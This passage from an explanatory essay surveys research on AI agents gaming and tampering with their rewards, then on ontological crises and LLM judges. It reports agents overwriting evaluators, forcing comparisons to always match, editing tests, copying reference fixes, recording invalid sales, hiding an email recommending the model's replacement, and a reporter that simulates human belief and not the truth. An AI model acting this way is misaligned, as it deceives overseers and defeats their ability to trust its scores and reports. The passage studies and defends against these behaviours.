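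In the pump example, writing the expected test answers into the control program is gaming, while editing the test script or the log is tampering. Published rates of "reward hacking" often combine the two, so they rarely measure tampering alone.

### METR's tests of o3

The best-known figures come from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR gave OpenAI's o3 model software development and AI research tasks from two suites, HCAST and RE-Bench. It found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives METR's RE-Bench figure as 30.4 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

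On RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have given the model the idea. But RE-Bench tasks are harder, and METR ran the model with different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scorer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the benchmark's scorer, not at stealing answers (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

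METR's examples from o3 include all three types of behavior. On a task that rewarded fast code, o3 returned a correct answer that the scoring program had already computed. That is gaming, because it only read the scorer's data. The same solution also stopped the scorer from measuring the true running time, which is input tampering. In another case o3 changed the comparison between its output and the correct one so that the two always counted as matching, and in a third it replaced the evaluation program with one that always reported success. Both are function tampering. METR's totals combine all three types.

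The totals are probably too low. METR searched for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the runs. When it used both methods on the same RE-Bench runs of an older Claude model, it found five cases in total. Inspecting high scores missed two of them, and having a model read the runs missed one.

METR also cautions that its evaluations don't give the model any reward. It treats the cheating as evidence that o3 learned to cheat in training, in environments presumably similar to the tests. The rates therefore describe what a trained model does when it can see a way to get a high score, not how often tampering earned reward during training.

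These figures are for o3, which is now an old model. For GPT-5, which came out later in 2025, Gabor and colleagues report that METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs (2.3 percent). That figure combines the two suites, so we can't compare it directly with either o3 rate.

### When a changed test file counts as tampering

EVILGENIE was built to make cheating easy. For each contest programming problem, the agent worked in a folder that also contained the test script and most of the test cases, and it could edit both. The results for 145 clearly specified problems were:

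| Agent | Hard-coded test answers | Changed test files before the final test | Deleted test files after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0.7% | 3.4% |

Hard-coding answers is gaming, but Gemini's changes to the test files gained it no undeserved passes. The 0.7 percent for Gemini is a single run, in which the agent edited the test script and removed its time limit. This was technically function tampering, but the finished program also passed the original tests. The 3.4 percent is five runs in which Gemini deleted the files after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. A detector that flags every change to the test files would have flagged all six runs.

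Agents sometimes have to change test files to complete a task. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the task required new tests. The study therefore used a narrower screen for tampering, based on signs such as the agent deleting checks or marking tests to be skipped.

An agent may also try to cheat with an edit that can't affect its score. *FrogNano* (2026) trains a small coding agent with a system that overwrites the agent's test files before scoring. Its rubric for reviewing runs records separately whether the agent tried to cheat and whether the attempt could have affected the score. An agent that deletes a check from a test file that will be overwritten has attempted function tampering, but its reward stays the same.

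### Cheating while an agent is in training

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, trained a model called Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to fix problems in real software. A test program gave each run a score of 1 or 0. While developing the system, the researchers found six ways in which the score could fail to reflect the agent's work, and they measured four of them before adding defences:

| Failure | Rate before defences | Type | Defence |
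|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edits test files | 2.4–19.4% | Function tampering, if the edit can affect the score | Withhold the tests until grading and undo edits to test files |
| Agent reads the repository's history | 4.6–20.5% | Gaming, if it copies the fix | Hide the history while the agent works |
| Agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Gaming | Block network access with a firewall the agent can't change |
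| Grader applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% | Fault in the grader | Remove the affected tasks |

Only the first row describes tampering. A repository's history may contain the fix that the agent is asked to write, and an agent that copies it gets a high score from tests that work as intended. The copied code may be good, but the tests can't show whether the agent worked out the fix or looked it up. Engineers also have ordinary reasons to read a project's history, so the 20.5 percent is at most a rough upper limit on copying by this route. In the last row the agent does nothing wrong, because the grader would pass the run whatever the agent did.

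Even a low rate of tampering can matter in training. LEGO-RL runs the agent eight times on each task and weights each run by

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Suppose seven runs fail without tampering and an eighth passes by editing the tests. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the tampered run gets a weight of 0.875/0.33, or about 2.6. If six of the other runs had passed and one had failed, the tampered run's weight would have been only about 0.4. If all eight runs had failed without tampering, the task would have had no effect on the model, because no run would have differed from the average. On the hardest tasks, one successful edit can therefore be the only behavior that training reinforces.

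Du and colleagues don't claim that their defences stop every way of exploiting the reward. Their table also doesn't show how often tampering succeeds, or how often the agent attempts it, once the defences are in place. Successful tampering should fall sharply if the system undoes edits to the tests. Attempts may fall more slowly, because undoing an edit removes its benefit but doesn't penalize the attempt.

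### Reasoning training and specification gaming

Training may also make models more willing to exploit scores in tasks they haven't seen before. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested this with eight settings. They counted an action as specification gaming if it scored highly on an evaluation but the model's developers or users hadn't intended it. Most of the behavior they measured is reward gaming:

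- In two coding settings, one test expects a wrong answer, and the model games the specification by passing it anyway.
- In a data-entry setting, the file describing one task is empty, and the model makes up an answer in the right format.
- In two multiple-choice settings, the model chooses a wrong or harmful answer because the prompt links it to a high score.
- In a sales setting, the model reaches its quota by recording an invalid sale.
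- In a customer-service setting, the model sends a rating link less often to angry customers than to friendly ones.
- In an email setting, the model hides a message that recommends replacing it with another assistant.

The last three are harder to classify because the model controls some of the information that reaches its evaluator. The customer-service model, for example, has instructions to give every customer the link. If it doesn't give the link to angry customers, the average rating no longer reflects how customers felt, which is arguably input tampering. None of the eight measures counts changes to a scoring program. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script and then invented a summary that would pass, but did not change the script.

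Every frontier model in the study sometimes gamed the specification in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. These models date mainly from 2025, so the ranking may no longer hold.

The researchers compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. These are relative increases, so a rate of 10 percent would rise to between 13.2 and 27 percent. The average increase was 43 percent in the non-coding settings and 301 percent in the coding ones.

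Part of the increase may come from greater ability. Some of the original models struggled with the more complicated settings, such as data entry, and a model has to get far enough in a task before it can game it. The researchers also couldn't see what the models had done in training, so they couldn't tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them. Letting a model reason more raised its average rate of gaming only slightly, and every model gamed less in at least one setting when it reasoned more.

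### Whether the agents mean to cheat

A high rate of cheating doesn't show what the agent was trying to do. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On other tasks, o3 reliably said its cheating was what the user wanted. o3 also sometimes searched for answer files that didn't exist, and METR counted those searches as reward hacking.

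METR added instructions such as one not to cheat and ran o3 20 times with each. The model still planned to cheat in most runs, which suggests that it had not merely misunderstood the task. In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs on one task, and clarifying the instructions made no difference. An instruction with more detail about the situation reduced this to 3 of 10. The replication also found signs that o3 had identified the task as an evaluation, so it may have treated the task as a game in which any way to get a high score was fair.

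Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success with prompts that named the specific exploit to avoid. These prompts reduced gaming to nearly zero in the sales setting but had less effect in the coding settings. A developer can write such a prompt only for an exploit that someone has already thought of.

An agent that knows it is cheating may still not want reward for its own sake, and none of these studies made the agent choose between getting a high score and completing the task. The rates also don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use, because METR's tasks were probably more like training environments than user requests, and many of the other tests were designed to offer an opportunity to cheat.

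METR paid people for high scores on its tasks, but knew of only one person who had cheated the way the models did. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

### Copying only the outputs to a fresh environment

Developers can penalize an agent whenever a monitor catches it cheating, but METR warns that this may teach the agent to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring process and then fixing them.

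Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, begin with a fix they call verifier separation. A verifier is the program that checks the agent's work and computes its reward. Their system first runs a reference solution and uses the files it changes to list the files an agent should produce. When an agent finishes its own attempt, the system copies only the listed files to a fresh environment and runs the verifier there.

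For the pump repair, the list might contain only the control program. As with testing on a protected machine, the agent then couldn't affect its score by changing the old log or test script, so the grader would once again read only the agent's outputs.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. They told the agents to get full marks without solving the task, so the results show how often cheating can succeed and not how often agents choose to cheat. The percentages below are the share of attempts that succeeded before and after separation:

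| What the agent received besides the task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.5 → 19.9 | 69.9 → 30.1 | 23.2 → 19.9 |
| Hints about known attacks | 88.2 → 3.9 | 95.4 → 18.3 | 23.2 → 3.3 |
| The verifier's code | 82.4 → 89.9 | 99.3 → 96.1 | 83.3 → 78.4 |

The hints all described tampering, meaning ways to interfere with the programs that the verifier runs or depends on. Separation made most of these attacks useless. Agents with hints became less successful than agents without them, probably because they followed the hints and tried attacks that no longer worked. Agents that could read the verifier's code were about as successful as before, since they could look for outputs that would pass its checks. Honest agents solved slightly more tasks after separation than before.

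### Attacks through the output

Separating the verifier from the agent can't help when the verifier accepts a bad output. In a wider audit of benchmark tasks, Zeng and colleagues found a verifier that searched a configuration file for a required line. An agent put the line in a comment, where it satisfied the search but had no effect on the system. This is reward gaming, and copying the file to another machine to check it there doesn't change the result.

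Separation also depends on which files are copied for scoring. If the list is too broad, the agent's interference can be copied along with its work. On one task, the system copied the agent's whole working folder, including tests that the agent had written, which could replace the genuine ones. If the list is too narrow, an honest agent can fail. This happened on another task when a repair to the list left out a file that a legitimate new solution needed.

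A coding agent's output is a program, and the verifier usually has to run it. In KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, Zeng and colleagues moved the verifier to a separate environment and the timer to a separate process. Without hints or the verifier's code, agents then cheated successfully in at most 3.1 percent of attempts, down from between 50.9 and 93.1 percent. With access to the verifier's code, they still succeeded in 74.2 to 96.9 percent. On one task, the submitted program overwrote the correct answers that the verifier had saved for comparison. The agent never had access to the verifier's environment, but its program carried out this input tampering when the verifier ran it.

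The researchers tried to close these remaining routes with up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. In each round, one agent looked for a way to cheat and another changed the verifier or the list of files to prevent it. On Terminal Bench, this reduced the cheating success rate of agents that could read the verifier's code to between 40.2 and 63.1 percent. Separation was still necessary. With repairs alone, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 92.8 percent of such attempts, compared with 63.1 percent with both repairs and separation.

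Developers who use a fresh environment can also lose evidence of tampering if they throw away the old one without checking it. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, takes the grade directly from the grader's output so that the agent can't forge it in a file. It also records signs of interference, such as a modified grader program. Records like these would let developers count tampering attempts that no longer affect the score. Zeng and colleagues have not yet used their hardened verifiers to train a model, so it is unknown whether training with them would reduce tampering attempts.

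## Ontological crises: goals stated in a discarded picture of the world

Copying an agent's files to a fresh machine protects a score from interference, but a utility function can also stop working without interference, because the agent has learned something. The agent's goal is stated in terms of an ontology, a set of objects and properties, and may no longer refer to anything once the agent adopts a better ontology.

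In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this situation an ontological crisis. In one of his examples, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum description, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all.

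An agent faces an ontological crisis only if its goal refers to particular variables in a model, it replaces those variables, and no person or procedure is available to determine how the goal carries over. An agent that doesn't meet all three conditions may still have other problems.

### Translating utility from one model to another

De Blanc proposes a procedure for resolving the crisis in small artificial models. The utility function U gives a number to each state of the agent's old model, O₀, but the agent now believes that a new model, O₁, is more accurate.

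Each model has a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. It then produces an observation, with probabilities that depend only on the new state. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of the next state, with one column for each current state. An output matrix A lists the probabilities of the observations, also with one column for each state. Both models have the same actions and observations.

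The procedure looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The new utility of a state s is then the average of the old utilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \varphi(s' \mid s)\, U(s')$$

The choice of φ should depend only on how the models work and not on the names of their states. If the two models are nearly identical apart from the names, φ should come close to matching their states one to one. To measure this, de Blanc adds a second map ψ from old states to new ones. (He writes it as φ⁻¹, although it may not be an exact inverse.)

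With good maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the current state with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new transition matrix gives. The same should hold in the other direction, and a translated state should lead to the right observations. The procedure therefore chooses φ and ψ to minimize

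$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \varphi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \psi) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \varphi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure used in the KL penalty in RLHF, summed over the columns of the matrices. The matrix before the bars is treated as the truth and the one after them as the approximation. The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, so the version above follows the paper's description in words. If an outcome is certain and the translation gives it probability p, it adds −log p to the divergence. This is 0 for a perfect prediction, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and infinite for a probability of zero.

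### A corridor with an extra square

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 anywhere else. The agent then discovers the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc searched for the best maps by hill-climbing, which means making small changes as long as they reduce the cost. The search found several local optima. The best φ after ten runs was:

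| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only old square 4 had any utility, so the last column gives the new utilities. The agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

The maps don't fit perfectly. Suppose the agent moves right from new square 2 to new square 3. Translated to the old corridor, it moves from old square 2 to old square 3. ψ then maps old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715 and to new square 3 with probability only 0.283. The penalty for this mismatch is −log 0.283, or about 1.26. Some misfit is unavoidable, because crossing the old corridor takes three steps and crossing the new one takes four.

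The cost function assigns infinite cost to a map that equates new square 4 with the old right end. Under that map, the old model predicts that the agent sees the right end from square 4, but the agent sees neither end from there. This rules out a map that one could also use to argue that the agent should stop one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than it expected.

The example is easy because the agent can observe the place it has to reach. A utility function that assigned 1 to the observation "right end" would have produced the same behavior without any map.

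Now suppose the goal had been old square 3, which looks the same to the agent as old square 2. With the new utilities in the third column, the agent goes to new square 4 and counts new square 3 as about half as good. That is correct if the designer wanted the agent one step from the right end, but not if the designer wanted it two steps from the left end, which is new square 3. Both descriptions picked out the same square in the four-square corridor, so the designer never had to choose between them. The procedure chooses by structural fit, which contains no information about what the designer wanted.

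### Other arbitrary choices

Colthurst (2013) raised a related problem in a post about the paper. An agent believes it lives on a line with positions 0 to 9, and each position's utility equals its number. It then learns the positions run from 0 to 99. If φ drops the last digit, positions 40 to 49 are all worth 4, so an agent at 40 gains nothing by moving to 41. Presumably the agent should value every step, with a utility such as x/10 for position x.

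A comment on the post replies that φ gives probabilities, so utility can change gradually. The corridor example partly supports this. If the four old squares had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would get 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. The new utilities have no flat stretches, but a step adds 1 near the ends and only about 0.5 in the middle, whereas every step added 1 under the old function.

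Colthurst concludes that the agent also needs "meta-preferences", which are preferences about utility functions. It might prefer functions that are smooth, symmetrical or easy to compute. The agent would pick the function it most prefers, provided that the new states corresponding to each old state have the right utility on average. But the designer has to supply the meta-preferences. For example, if an agent is cautious about risking one resource and then discovers another, its old utility function doesn't determine whether it should be cautious about the new one too.

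The measure of fit is also open to question. In the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a commenter asked why the paper used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if the truth and the approximation are swapped. The paper specifies an order without defending it. Reversing the order would make the divergence infinite for every pair of maps for the corridor, because both models are deterministic and no translation reproduces them exactly.

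Another commenter thought it was too early to look for algorithms while so many philosophical questions remained open. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He also leaves open how to handle continuous models, or models whose time steps differ in length.

### Diamonds when the physics changes

The standard illustration comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment. The agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Human values are hard to define, but this goal looks exact, so any remaining trouble can't come from a vague definition.

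Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent represents each atom as a token with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts tokens of type 6 whose lists contain exactly four others of type 6. Experiments then lead the agent to adopt a new model that represents matter as protons, neutrons and electrons and has no tokens of type 6. The old function either can't run on this model or returns zero for every possible future, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

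A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and describes it as an open problem with no candidate formula. The corridor procedure doesn't solve this problem because it needs complete lists of the states in both models.

Even a sensible translation may involve new decisions about value. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The old model had one type for both, so the old utility function doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 should count. Arbital compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. Someone who has only valued whole human minds may learn that minds have parts and then have to decide how to value an animal with some of those parts.

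The first crisis would probably occur when the agent found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, long before it discovered anything new about matter. Token 6 could then disappear even though the agent's physics stayed the same, and a belief-based reward still defined by that token would give wrong results when applied to the new model.

### An agent that can't change its ontology

An important objection is that an agent may never abandon its first ontology. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the ways the world could be. If the prior and the utility function both cover only universes made of classical atoms, no experiment can make the agent believe in a universe made of anything else.

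Arbital works through this case with a variant of AIXI. The agent still has to explain the results of quantum experiments, so it looks for the simplest atomic universe that would produce them. That universe probably contains an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The utility function applies to that universe without translation, so the agent never reaches the crisis that de Blanc described.

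Arbital replies that the designers still don't get their diamonds. The agent now tries to maximize the amount of diamond in the imaginary atomic universe that contains the computer, and its behavior is hard to predict. Arbital also points out that an agent that can't believe in a certain kind of universe behaves just like one that believes in it but doesn't care what happens there.

For example, suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.999 to a universe of nuclei, where its utility function finds no carbon and returns 0, and 0.001 to a universe of fundamental atoms. Plan A would make a thousand diamonds in the universe of nuclei and none in the universe of fundamental atoms. Plan B would make one diamond in the universe of fundamental atoms and none in the universe of nuclei. Plan A has an expected utility of 0 and plan B has 0.001, so the agent chooses plan B. It would have made the same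 choice if its prior had excluded nuclei altogether, with expected utilities of 0 and 1.

The objection therefore shows that the utility function need not become undefined, but it doesn't show that the original goal is preserved. Designers who let an agent change its ontology have to provide a translation of the goal into the new one. If they keep the ontology fixed, the agent can be badly wrong about what its actions affect.

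### Goals about observations

A utility function over observations doesn't refer to the hidden states of any model, so it still applies when the model changes. AIXI has a goal of this kind, the sum of its rewards, and could hardly have any other, because its hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs. According to Arbital, the predicted inputs are the only parts of these programs with a known meaning, and nobody knows how to tell which of the other parts represent diamonds.

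De Blanc accepts that this avoids the crisis but finds it unsatisfactory because the agent may try to manipulate its reward signal, as the robot did when it hung a photograph in front of the vault camera. The solution is also incomplete, since he assumes that the agent's set of possible observations never changes and leaves the replacement of sensors as an open problem. If the utility function counted patterns in one camera's images, it could be undefined for a new camera with a different image format.

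A commenter on the Arbital article takes the objection further, arguing that the problem is an artifact of the toy example. In the commenter's view, writing a model of the world by hand and pointing to the diamonds in it was a dead end anyway. A real system would have to learn from its observations what a word such as "programmer" refers to, and the same learning process could find the referent again after the system's model of physics changed. The commenter still accepts that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem.

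The article itself suggests a similar approach, identifying diamonds as whatever causes the pictures that people have labelled as diamonds. This definition would still work after many changes to the agent's model, but it needs a model in which the agent can trace causes. A picture also has more than one cause, and the light that formed it may have come from a diamond or from a photograph of one.

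### Who supplies the translation

When several translations fit, the agent could ask its programmers which one to use. Arbital describes asking as preferable to averaging over the candidates, especially if they would lead to different plans. But the description the agent uses to identify its programmers also belongs to an ontology. If that description says that programmers are made of carbon atoms, the agent may be unable to find them after its ontology changes, which is when it needs to ask.

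The evidence for a new theory may also supply the translation φ between the old theory and the new one. Colthurst gives the example of special relativity, which changed the range of possible velocities and also gave the rule for combining them. He therefore thinks that φ should usually be treated as known. Even when φ is known, there are still gaps, which the meta-preferences he proposes are meant to fill.

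Designers could also prepare for a change of ontology before they switch the agent on. De Blanc suggests that they write a utility function for one ontology they understand, specify a family of others that the agent might come to believe in, and translate the function to each of them automatically. The agent would then start with a complete utility function, but only for the ontologies in that family.

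## Whether rewards stated in natural language avoid the ontological crisis

De Blanc's agent has a goal stated in the variables of its model of the world. Developers of language models usually write instructions in ordinary language instead, such as "avoid causing harm", and a grader decides how well each output follows them.

### How words become a score

One well-known method is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two phases. In the first, a model answers potentially harmful requests, and a copy of the model criticizes each answer in light of a principle drawn at random from a written list, the constitution. The model revises its answer, and the cycle repeats several times with new principles. The developers then train a new model on the revisions. In the second phase, the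 new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model decides which answer in each pair better follows a principle drawn at random from the constitution. These decisions supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

A judge with a rubric scores outputs directly against written criteria, but a reward model trained on human preferences may involve no written rule, only the annotators' own idea of a harmful reply.

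In each case the grader scores the words the policy outputs. The policy might represent a disk as a set of files, as blocks of data, or in some way that nobody can describe, but the grader's formula doesn't refer to any of these representations. If training changed the policy's internal representation but not its outputs, the scores would stay the same.

### Why the crisis might disappear

Like the utility functions over observations that de Blanc discussed, a grader that scores text still applies when the agent's model of the world changes, because it returns a number for any text, whatever the policy has learned about physics.

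Ordinary words have also remained useful as science has changed. People spoke of harm before they knew about bacteria or radiation. When they learned that these could make someone ill, they counted exposure to them as harm without having to redefine the word. The agent whose utility function counted atoms of type 6 could not adapt in this way, because its function was defined only for those tokens.

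Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological crisis in humans*, contrasts people with an imagined robot that collects spare change around the house and crashes when a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics. People who learn physics keep their everyday model, along with the values that refer to it, and use the physics only for certain predictions. They can therefore avoid causing pain without first deciding which movements of particles constitute it. A judge trained on human writing might also learn to keep the everyday model and its values.

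A judge can also use context that a fixed formula ignores, for example by interpreting "harm" differently in a question about surgery than in a threat. If it still gets cases wrong, the developers can carry the goal over to new cases by rewriting the rubric or retraining the judge. They can do this only between rounds of training, since a frozen judge keeps its old interpretation until the round ends.

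These are good reasons to think that a reward stated in words will not become undefined, but they don't show that it will stay correct. When the robot crashed, its owner could see that something had gone wrong, but a grader that misapplies "harm" returns an ordinary-looking number, and training continues with it. The grader, the policy and the people who use the word must each still help determine how it applies to a new case.

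### The grader has to choose a reading

A judge applying a rule to "minimize harm" might count only physical injury, or it might also count distress and damage to a reputation. He and colleagues point out that it may also switch between these readings unpredictably, because Constitutional AI has nothing like an appeal court to hold it to one of them. They had GPT-4 play an elevator controller bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When told that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator to protect them. When told that some time had passed, it let them out because longer confinement might do more harm. This is only one conversation with an old model, but the model reached opposite verdicts under the same rule.

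The difficulty grows as outputs get further from the examples the grader learned from. People care about far more than they can demonstrate, so an AI must predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. A grader faces the same problem whenever a policy produces an output that no annotator has compared.

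According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), an LLM judge that has to return a verdict must settle on one interpretation of words such as "objectivity", even where political traditions understand them differently. The verdict then looks as if it followed from the rubric alone, although it also depends on the interpretation the judge chose. A person judging the same case might have reported that the rubric didn't cover it, which would have shown the developers where to revise the rubric, but a single number doesn't include that information.

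### How far judges agree when the rubric is unclear

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested judges on cases where written principles conflict. They had language models generate more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's computing costs. They gave OpenAI's published specification for its models to three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which assessed whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it.

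Each pair of judges agreed about 70 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, which the statistic kappa corrects for:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42, which implies that Pₑ was about 48 percent. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the same principles.

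How developers combine such judges' verdicts can matter more than which judges they choose. On the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, judges deciding by majority vote found that all five models had given a faulty or doubtful answer in 9.7 percent of cases, compared with 49.4 percent when one judge's objection was enough.

Judges do much better when there is a fact to check. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared judges with people on the accuracy of answers. The models that passed its test had kappas between 0.781 and 0.816, against a human baseline of 0.801. The test selected models close to that baseline, so the narrow range is expected, but the result does show that judges this close to people exist. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) changed only the rubric, keeping the same items, five judges and three human raters. On a rubric about the quality of answers to cultural questions,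 which raters could largely verify, agreement between judges and raters was 88 percent as high as agreement among raters. On two subjective rubrics, it was 58 and 66 percent as high.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the rules prescribed how to grade both aspects of an answer, all 29 graders agreed well, with an alpha of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement). Where the rules didn't specify how to grade one aspect, two examiners read them one way and the third another, and both readings were coherent. None of the 26 models reproduced the third examiner's reading. A study with 15 answers and one dissenter can't establish how often models miss minority readings, but it shows that 26 judges can agree on a question that divides the experts. Consensus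 among judges is therefore weak evidence that a rule has only one reasonable meaning.

An obvious remedy is to rewrite the unclear parts of the rubric. He et al. tried this on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. They also tried telling the judges how to interpret the rules. Both changes made a panel of judges more consistent, but judges can become more consistent by settling on the wrong reading. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, checked for this with five judges from three providers and nearly 130,000 requests. An editor model rewrote the criteria that had divided the judges most. On a set of text summaries, the judges then agreed with one another more than they did after edits to arbitrary criteria, but their agreement with human experts changed by −0.007 on Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two raters rank the same items. The 95 percent confidence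 interval ran from −0.037 to 0.021, so any improvement was probably tiny. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the amount the researchers had set in advance.

These experiments varied how clear or contested the rubric was but did not introduce new kinds of object, so they are only indirect evidence about the ontological crisis. Still, they give reason to doubt that fluency with a word is enough for a judge to preserve its meaning in cases the rubric's writers never considered.

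### What the policy knows and what it says

A grader that understands English perfectly can still score only what the policy writes. The policy may represent the world in quite different terms, so something has to translate between those terms and English. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls the task of finding the right translation "ontology identification" in the simplified case where the AI makes its predictions from an explicit probabilistic model. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of that work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

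Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault with a camera. One part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after a series of actions. To do this, it must work out what will happen in the room, including whether a thief will tamper with the camera, much as the robot could by hanging a photograph in front of the lens. The designers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

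Two quite different reporters could do well in this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor stores what is at each position in space, this reporter finds the position of the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the room.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person would believe after seeing them.

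When people can tell what happened, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers. Their answers differ when the plan is too complicated for people to follow and the video is misleading. If the diamond is gone but the video shows it in place, the direct translator gives the answer "gone" and the human simulator gives the answer "safe".

Training gives no reason to prefer the direct translator to the human simulator, and mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong because a video misled them. The direct translator matches 990 labels, but a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 because it also predicts the mistakes.

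Christiano and colleagues considered penalties that might favour the honest reporter. A penalty on complexity might do so because the honest reporter could be simpler, needing only the translation and not a whole model of human reasoning. But the translation grows more complicated as the predictor does, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so with a large enough predictor the honest reporter becomes the more complex one. A penalty on computing time seemed more promising, because the honest reporter can reuse work the predictor has already done. It might still fail if the training questions are so easy that simulating a person takes little computation.

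They were looking for a method that would work in the worst case, so a counterexample only had to be possible. They thought it unlikely that an AI would replace human concepts with some deeper physics, as in the usual stories about ontological crises. They worried more about a messy mismatch, in which part of a model's thinking has no short explanation in human terms. They also said that language models might mostly use human concepts.

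A model that writes "the data is safe" might be translating what it has worked out about the data, or it might be predicting what a satisfied person would say. A grader of text gives both the same score. De Blanc's agent needed a translation before it could act, but a policy trained on text can act, write fluently and score well while nobody knows whether its words express what it has worked out.

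### When people's own concepts give no answer

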